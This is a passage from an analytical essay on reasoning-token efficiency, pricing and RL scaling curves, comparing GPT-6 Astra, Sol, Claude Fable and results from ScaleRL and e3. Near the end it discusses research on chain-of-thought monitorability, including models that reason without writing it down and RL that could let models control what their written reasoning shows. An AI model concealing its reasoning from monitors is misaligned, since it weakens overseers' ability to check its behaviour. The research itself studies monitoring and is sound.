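On the first version of the index, Astra and its predecessor tied at max effort. Astra used fewer tokens, but its higher price per token outweighed the saving, so its max-effort point moved left on the token axis and right on the cost axis. A lower effort setting might have scored nearly as well for less money, so the comparison at max effort may understate Astra's advantage.

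A model's price can also change when the model doesn't. In July, Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. By September, OpenAI had cut these prices to $4 and $20, which moved Sol's whole curve left on the cost axis. At Sol's original prices, Astra's output tokens would have cost about 1.7 times as much as Sol's instead of 2.5 times.

Token prices also don't measure how much computation each token needs. A larger model usually needs more computation per token, so using fewer tokens may save proportionally less computation, or none. Astra generates about 54 tokens per second and Sol about 68. Astra may be slower because it is larger, but hardware and the number of users also affect speed, and OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size. If computation per token had risen as much as the price, Astra at max effort would need about 60% more computation per task than Sol,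 despite writing fewer tokens.

Output-token counts also exclude the text a model reads. At $50 per million, Astra's 27,000 output tokens cost $1.35, or about 41% of its average cost of $3.26 per task. The rest is the cost of input, including files, tool results and earlier parts of the same job. On the separate Coding Agent Index, which runs models inside coding software, Astra used a third of Sol's tokens but cost about 15% more per task. At Sol's prices, Astra would have cost 46% as much as Sol. That 54% saving is smaller than the two-thirds reduction in tokens because different kinds of token have different prices, and Astra did not reduce them all equally.

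Using fewer tokens doesn't always make a model more efficient. On GDPval-AA v2, Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, but Astra's rating was about 45 Elo points lower. Astra may have stopped too early on some tasks. If so, it moved down the same curve rather than shifting the curve.

### The tie with Claude Fable 5.1

On version 4.3, Astra also tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task, while Fable used 78,000, or 2.9 times as many. Both models have the same prices per token, so no price change affects this comparison. Astra cost 57% less per task, a slightly smaller saving than in output tokens, because input makes up a larger share of its cost.

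The ratio of 2.9 probably overstates the difference. Fable and Astra both also score 53 at their extra-high settings. When a curve is this flat, max effort adds tokens without changing the rounded score, so the ratio depends on how many tokens each company lets its model use. It would be fairer to compare the fewest tokens each model needs to reach 53.

The tie also depends on which version of the index is used. On version 4.1.1, OpenAI's table shows Fable ahead by 65.7 to 61.2. Astra did not reach Fable's score at any setting, so no token saving could be measured at that score. Even on version 4.3, Artificial Analysis puts Fable's top two settings on the cost frontier, although they cost more than twice as much as Astra for the same rounded score. Their unrounded scores must therefore be slightly higher.

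### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the new model scored five points higher on version 5 of the general index, which puts it at about 62. It matched its predecessor on the Coding Agent Index. A programmer and a scientist could therefore disagree about whether the curve had moved.

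The company's article does not report how many tokens GPT-6.2 Astra used, so the five points could come from an upward shift of the curve, longer work or both. The new model is on the token frontier, but this is weak evidence of efficiency because only Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher. At its best setting, GPT-6.2 Astra would be on the frontier however many tokens it used, unless Fable needed fewer. GPT-6.2 Astra's price per token is 20% lower, which would move its curve left on a cost axis even if its token use had not changed.

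GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task. Most of the saving comes from price, because its tokens cost a fifth as much. If the two models get the same discounts on stored text, the rest comes from GPT-6.2 Sol using about a quarter fewer tokens, weighted by price.

### FrontierMath: one benchmark and one level of accuracy

Epoch AI avoided the problem of a changing index by fixing both the benchmark and the score. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy in April 2025. GPT-5.2 reached the same accuracy with about 5 million that December. Epoch AI compared o4-mini at high effort with GPT-5.2 at low effort, which is a sensible way to measure a leftward shift because the two settings have the same accuracy rather than the same name.

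The shift is about 8.6-fold in tokens but only roughly threefold in cost, because GPT-5.2's tokens were a little more than three times as expensive. Part of the reduction in tokens may come from using a larger model, since OpenAI sold o4-mini as a small, cheap model and GPT-5.2 as its main one. The 8.6-fold figure applies only at 27% accuracy and may differ at other levels.

### What else changed between releases

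OpenAI describes Astra as the product of "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so RL was only one of several changes. The training data also differ, since Sol's knowledge cutoff is February 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, and Astra's is April. We therefore can't credit the shift to RL alone, and the same is true of the threefold gap that Ord found between o3 and GPT-5.

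Some of the token savings may come from reasoning that the model no longer writes down. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, partly because Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps. Epoch AI notes that models are rapidly improving at solving problems without written reasoning. It thinks that RL is not driving this trend and that the trend may depend on larger models. If so, better pre-training could move a curve left even with the same RL.

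Companies also train their models to be concise. Epoch AI gives the example of Anthropic, which substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. This training may use RL, but a model that learns to skip unnecessary steps has not necessarily learned to solve harder problems.

The software around a model can also shift its results. Willison reports two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out unfamiliar environments. With the benchmark's default software, Astra scored 62.7% and the run cost $26,000. With OpenAI software that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. On a plot of score against cost, the second result is higher and further left, with no further training of the model.

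## Predicting beyond the last measured point: ScaleRL and tests at longer reasoning lengths

People extend these curves past their last measured point for two reasons. A laboratory deciding whether to continue an RL run extrapolates to more training compute to predict how accurate later checkpoints will be. A user with a hard problem extrapolates to more tokens to predict whether the existing model would solve it with a longer answer. A good forecast of one is little help with the other, because only more training changes the model.

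In both cases, a straight line on a logarithmic axis eventually stops fitting, because accuracy must stay between 0% and 100% and the real curve has to bend before it reaches either limit.

### Why early points barely constrain the ceiling

A simple formula for a curve that levels off is:

accuracy = A / (1 + m/n)

Here n is the answer length in thousands of tokens, A is the ceiling, and m is the length at which accuracy reaches half of A. The table compares two invented models.

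| Tokens per answer | A = 60, m = 10 | A = 95, m = 16.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 2,000 | 10.0% | 10.3% |
| 4,000 | 17.1% | 18.6% |
| 16,000 | 36.9% | 46.9% |
| 100,000 | 54.5% | 81.6% |

The two models are never more than 1.5 points apart up to 4,000 tokens, although their ceilings differ by 35 points. When n is much smaller than m, the formula is close to (A/m) × n. A/m is 6.0 for the first model and 5.8 for the second, so tests with short answers measure this ratio but barely constrain the ceiling A. The gap reaches ten points only at about 16,000 tokens, and even that is no larger than the uncertainty of ±10 points on mid-range AIME scores in the JetBrains study.

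### ScaleRL: forecasting the second half of a training run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a similar curve to predict how accuracy would rise with more RL. Their experiments, mostly run at Meta, took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). They fitted this S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

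C is the training compute, R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If R₀ is zero and B is one, this formula becomes the one above, with compute in place of tokens.

ScaleRL is the training recipe the team chose after comparing many options. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and held out 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times. The fits left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when accuracy rises quickly and less regularly.

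In the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained for another 50,000. The later scores closely followed the prediction, which had a ceiling of 64.5%. A forecast for a larger model, extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000, was also accurate. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings that varied by at most 1.5 points either way, so the team treats differences of less than two points as noise.

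These forecasts were accurate, but they were easier than they seem from the number of GPU-hours. According to the fitted parameters, the longest run had made about 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would make about 98% by 100,000, a further rise of at most three points. Extending the curve in a straight line from its slope at 50,000 GPU-hours would have given a rise of at most five points. The test confirmed that a curve already flattening would continue to flatten. Forecasting the ceiling while accuracy is still climbing steeply would be much harder.

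The choice of formula also matters. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law (A − D/C^B, where D is a constant) to the first half of the same run, it predicted a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500 lowered that to 74%. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times, which the full run confirmed. But a laboratory with only the first half of a run must choose a formula before it can see which one works. The fitting program also considered only ceilings between 45% and 80%, so it could not have returned 95% for any run, although the best fit was well inside that range.

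A fitted ceiling describes one training recipe, and a better recipe can raise it. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Training can also break down in ways that a smooth curve would not predict. The team's version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more attempts reached the length limit. Some runs with small batches stopped improving on other benchmarks while their scores on the held-out problems kept rising, so a good forecast for one set of problems may not hold for another.

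Ord's projection that RL would need a million times more compute extends a straight line over six tenfold increases. The forecasts for the two large ScaleRL runs covered increases of only 2 and 2.8 times.

### A longer limit: slower training and a higher ceiling

Khatri and colleagues also raised the number of tokens the model could generate during training.

| Limit in training | GPU-hours to half the gain (C_mid) | Steepness (B) | Fitted ceiling (A) |
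|---|---|---|---|
| About 14,000 tokens | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| About 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |

With the longer limit, the model needed 4.4 times as much compute to reach half of its total gain, but its ceiling was 3.5 points higher. A team that compared the two runs early would have chosen the shorter limit and ended up with the less accurate model.

We can't tell from these fits how much of the 3.5 points comes from better reasoning. If the team tested each model at its own training limit, the second model could also use more than twice as many tokens in the test. Testing both final checkpoints at both limits would separate the two effects. Unfinished answers probably account for less of the difference than in the JetBrains study, because ScaleRL interrupts reasoning that runs too long and makes the model answer. With the shorter limit, the interruption came at a random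 point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens.

### A 2026 test of the S-curve

A year later, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both the S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and programming. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

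The two formulas fitted about equally well over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts up to twice the compute were reliable for mathematics and average scores, but less reliable for programming and planning.

Cheng and colleagues also explain why both formulas fit so well at first. In a simplified mathematical model of RL, they prove that the error of either formula shrinks with the square of the range it covers, so halving the range cuts the error to about a quarter. We should therefore expect both formulas to fit closely over a short stretch of training, and a close fit there is not evidence for either.

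The fitted ceilings show how uncertain the S-curve can be. The team fitted each set of scores twice, measuring compute first in GPU-hours and then in training steps.

| Training and benchmark | Score at step 200 | Ceiling, using GPU-hours | Ceiling, using steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: AIME 2024 | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Mathematics: LiveCodeBench | 35.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed: MATH500 | 88.3% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
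| Mixed: LiveCodeBench | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |

The model trained on mathematics had improved by only six points on LiveCodeBench, from 29.4%, yet the best-fitting curve rises to a ceiling of 100%. On that curve, getting halfway there would take more than a million GPU-hours. For the mixed run on the same benchmark, changing the unit of compute moves the ceiling by more than ten points, even though the scores are identical. When the measured points hardly bend, a wide range of ceilings fits them almost equally well. Anyone who publishes a ceiling should therefore report how much it moves under other reasonable fits.

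RL gains also level off outside mathematics and programming. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge whether content broke Meta's policies and found the same S-shaped rise in performance. When they rewarded only the correct verdict, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 in a typical run, and performance soon stopped improving.

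### Giving a model more tokens than it had in training

A tester can check whether longer answers would help by giving a trained model more tokens than it could use during training. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *e3* with several open reasoning models on AIME 2025. Raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 32,000, which was 1.5 to 2 times the models' training limits, barely improved accuracy.

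They explain when extra tokens should help with a simple model of a long chain of thought, in which the language model tries one answer after another and checks each of them:

accuracy = 1 − p^k

Here p is the probability that one try fails, and k is the number of tries that fit into the answer. If p is 0.8, one try gives an accuracy of 20%, four give 59% and eight give 83%. Training can shift the curve upward by lowering p, or extend the range over which tokens help by teaching the language model to keep trying instead of stopping. The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that the model always recognises a correct answer. Real curves level off sooner, partly because the model can't solve some problems however often it tries.

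The ability to check answers made a large difference in their experiments with a small Llama model. In Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. After training on this task with caps of about 500 to 1,000 tokens, the model kept improving at budgets 8 to 16 times as large. The model was poor at checking its multiplication of long numbers, and 16 times as many tokens improved its accuracy on that task by no more than 2%. When the researchers first trained the model on worked multiplications that included checks, it also benefited from longer answers.

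Setlur and colleagues then trained models on easy mathematics problems with caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The model with the smallest cap did best when tested at 4,000 tokens but did not improve between 8,000 and 32,000, much like the models that had internalized their budgets in the JetBrains study. The model trained with the 16,000-token cap did worse than the one trained with the 8,000-token cap when both were tested at 16,000 tokens, because RL learns less reliably from very long attempts. In the ScaleRL experiments, a longer limit slowed training at first and improved results only later, so the 16,000-token run might have caught up if given more compute.

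The e3 method avoids this problem by training on easy problems with a cap of 8,000 tokens, then on harder ones with a cap of 16,000. The researchers started from Qwen3-1.7B and raised its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 35.5% to 43.8%. The trained model's accuracy kept rising up to 32,000 tokens, twice its largest training cap. The model did better when it continued without prompting than when the testers repeatedly added "Wait". This shows that training can extend a curve beyond the training cap, but the evidence covers only one doubling, on a 30-problem test, with a very small model.

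Qu and colleagues ran a similar test with meta reinforcement fine-tuning, their method that also rewards progress during reasoning. They trained models with a cap of about 16,000 tokens and tested them up to about 32,000 by making them continue two, four, six or eight times. On AIME 2025, their method did best on the area measure at every length, meaning it had the smallest average gap between a model's curve and perfect accuracy. Some models with ordinary training stopped improving or fell back to the original model's level.

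However, the area measure can improve after accuracy has stopped rising. Suppose a model averages 30% over its first 16,000 tokens and then stays at 40% for the next 16,000. Its average over the whole range rises to 35%, so the gap shrinks even though accuracy did not rise during the extra tokens. The result is good evidence that the method kept its lead at longer lengths, but weaker evidence that its accuracy was still increasing.

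A model can also use extra tokens for more attempts instead of longer ones. Cheng and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from their Qwen model before and after RL on mathematics, and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. BoxNet is a planning task that the original model rarely solved.

| Benchmark | One attempt, before RL | One attempt, after RL | 1,024 attempts, before RL | 1,024 attempts, after RL |
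|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

RL roughly doubled accuracy with one attempt on all three tests, but with 1,024 attempts the original model was ahead on AIME 2024 and behind on the other two. A lead with one attempt is therefore a poor guide to the lead with 1,024. The AIME differences at 1,024 attempts are only two problems each, so the BoxNet result is the most convincing.

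### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

An S-curve never falls, so extrapolating with one assumes that extra reasoning never lowers accuracy. Such a drop is also hard to detect by comparing long answers with short ones, because models write more on harder problems. A better test is to use budget forcing at several points in the same chain of thought.

Qu and colleagues did this with a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. They split its reasoning wherever it changed direction with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Each new segment tended to raise accuracy when the reasoning had six to ten segments, but when it had 41 to 45, accuracy did not rise steadily and sometimes fell. On those problems, stopping the model earlier and taking the most common of several answers worked better than letting it continue.

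The clearest declines come from older or smaller models, including the one in *Does Thinking More always Help?* that lost accuracy when testers kept telling it to think more. For current models, published scores mostly show the curve flattening. GPT-6 Astra's score on the Intelligence Index rises or stays the same at each higher effort setting, and both DeepSeek-V4 models scored higher at Max than at High on all four benchmarks compared earlier.

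These averages can hide losses on individual questions, as Sun and colleagues found with Inkling. Companies also choose where the highest setting stops. A model that ends its reasoning at a sensible point may never reach the length at which more reasoning would lower its accuracy, so accuracy could still fall beyond the end of its published curve.

### Answers without written reasoning

At the other end of the curve, the model answers without writing out any reasoning. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero tokens. The formula A / (1 + m/n) predicts zero accuracy there, but real models can answer many questions directly, so a realistic curve needs a starting level, like R₀ in the ScaleRL formula.

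Pre-training seems to be the main influence on that level. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studied what makes the written reasoning of OpenAI models less useful for monitoring them. The models' ability to reason without writing closely tracked improvements in pre-training, measured by perplexity (how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text). Some changes to model architecture also improved this ability. RL could instead make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows.

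draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that models with lower perplexity before fine-tuning can do more without written reasoning afterwards. The post also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes each token through some of the same layers more than once. If so, each of its tokens involves more computation than the model's size alone would suggest, and a leftward shift on the token axis would partly reflect work that has moved out of the written answer.

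This is not a problem for checkpoints from one RL run, because they all share the same pre-training. But an upward shift between two released models can come from a better base model. Suppose an older model scores 20% without reasoning and 60% with 16,000 tokens, while a newer one scores 35% and 75%. The newer model leads by 15 points at both lengths, so better pre-training could explain the whole lead, even if the company also did more RL.

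GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index is largest with reasoning turned off, which partly fits this explanation. But we can't attribute that whole lead to pre-training, because many of the index's tests involve tools and long tasks, and RL can improve performance on those even when the model writes no reasoning.

A better base model can gain more from the same RL, so subtracting the gap at zero tokens from the gap at long lengths would not isolate the effect of RL. Khatri and colleagues used the ScaleRL recipe on an eight-billion-parameter model and the much larger Llama-4 Scout. Scout's fitted ceiling was 71%, compared with 61% for the smaller model, and it surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. A company could measure this interaction between base model and RL by giving two base models the same RL and testing each before and after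 training, with no reasoning and at several longer budgets.
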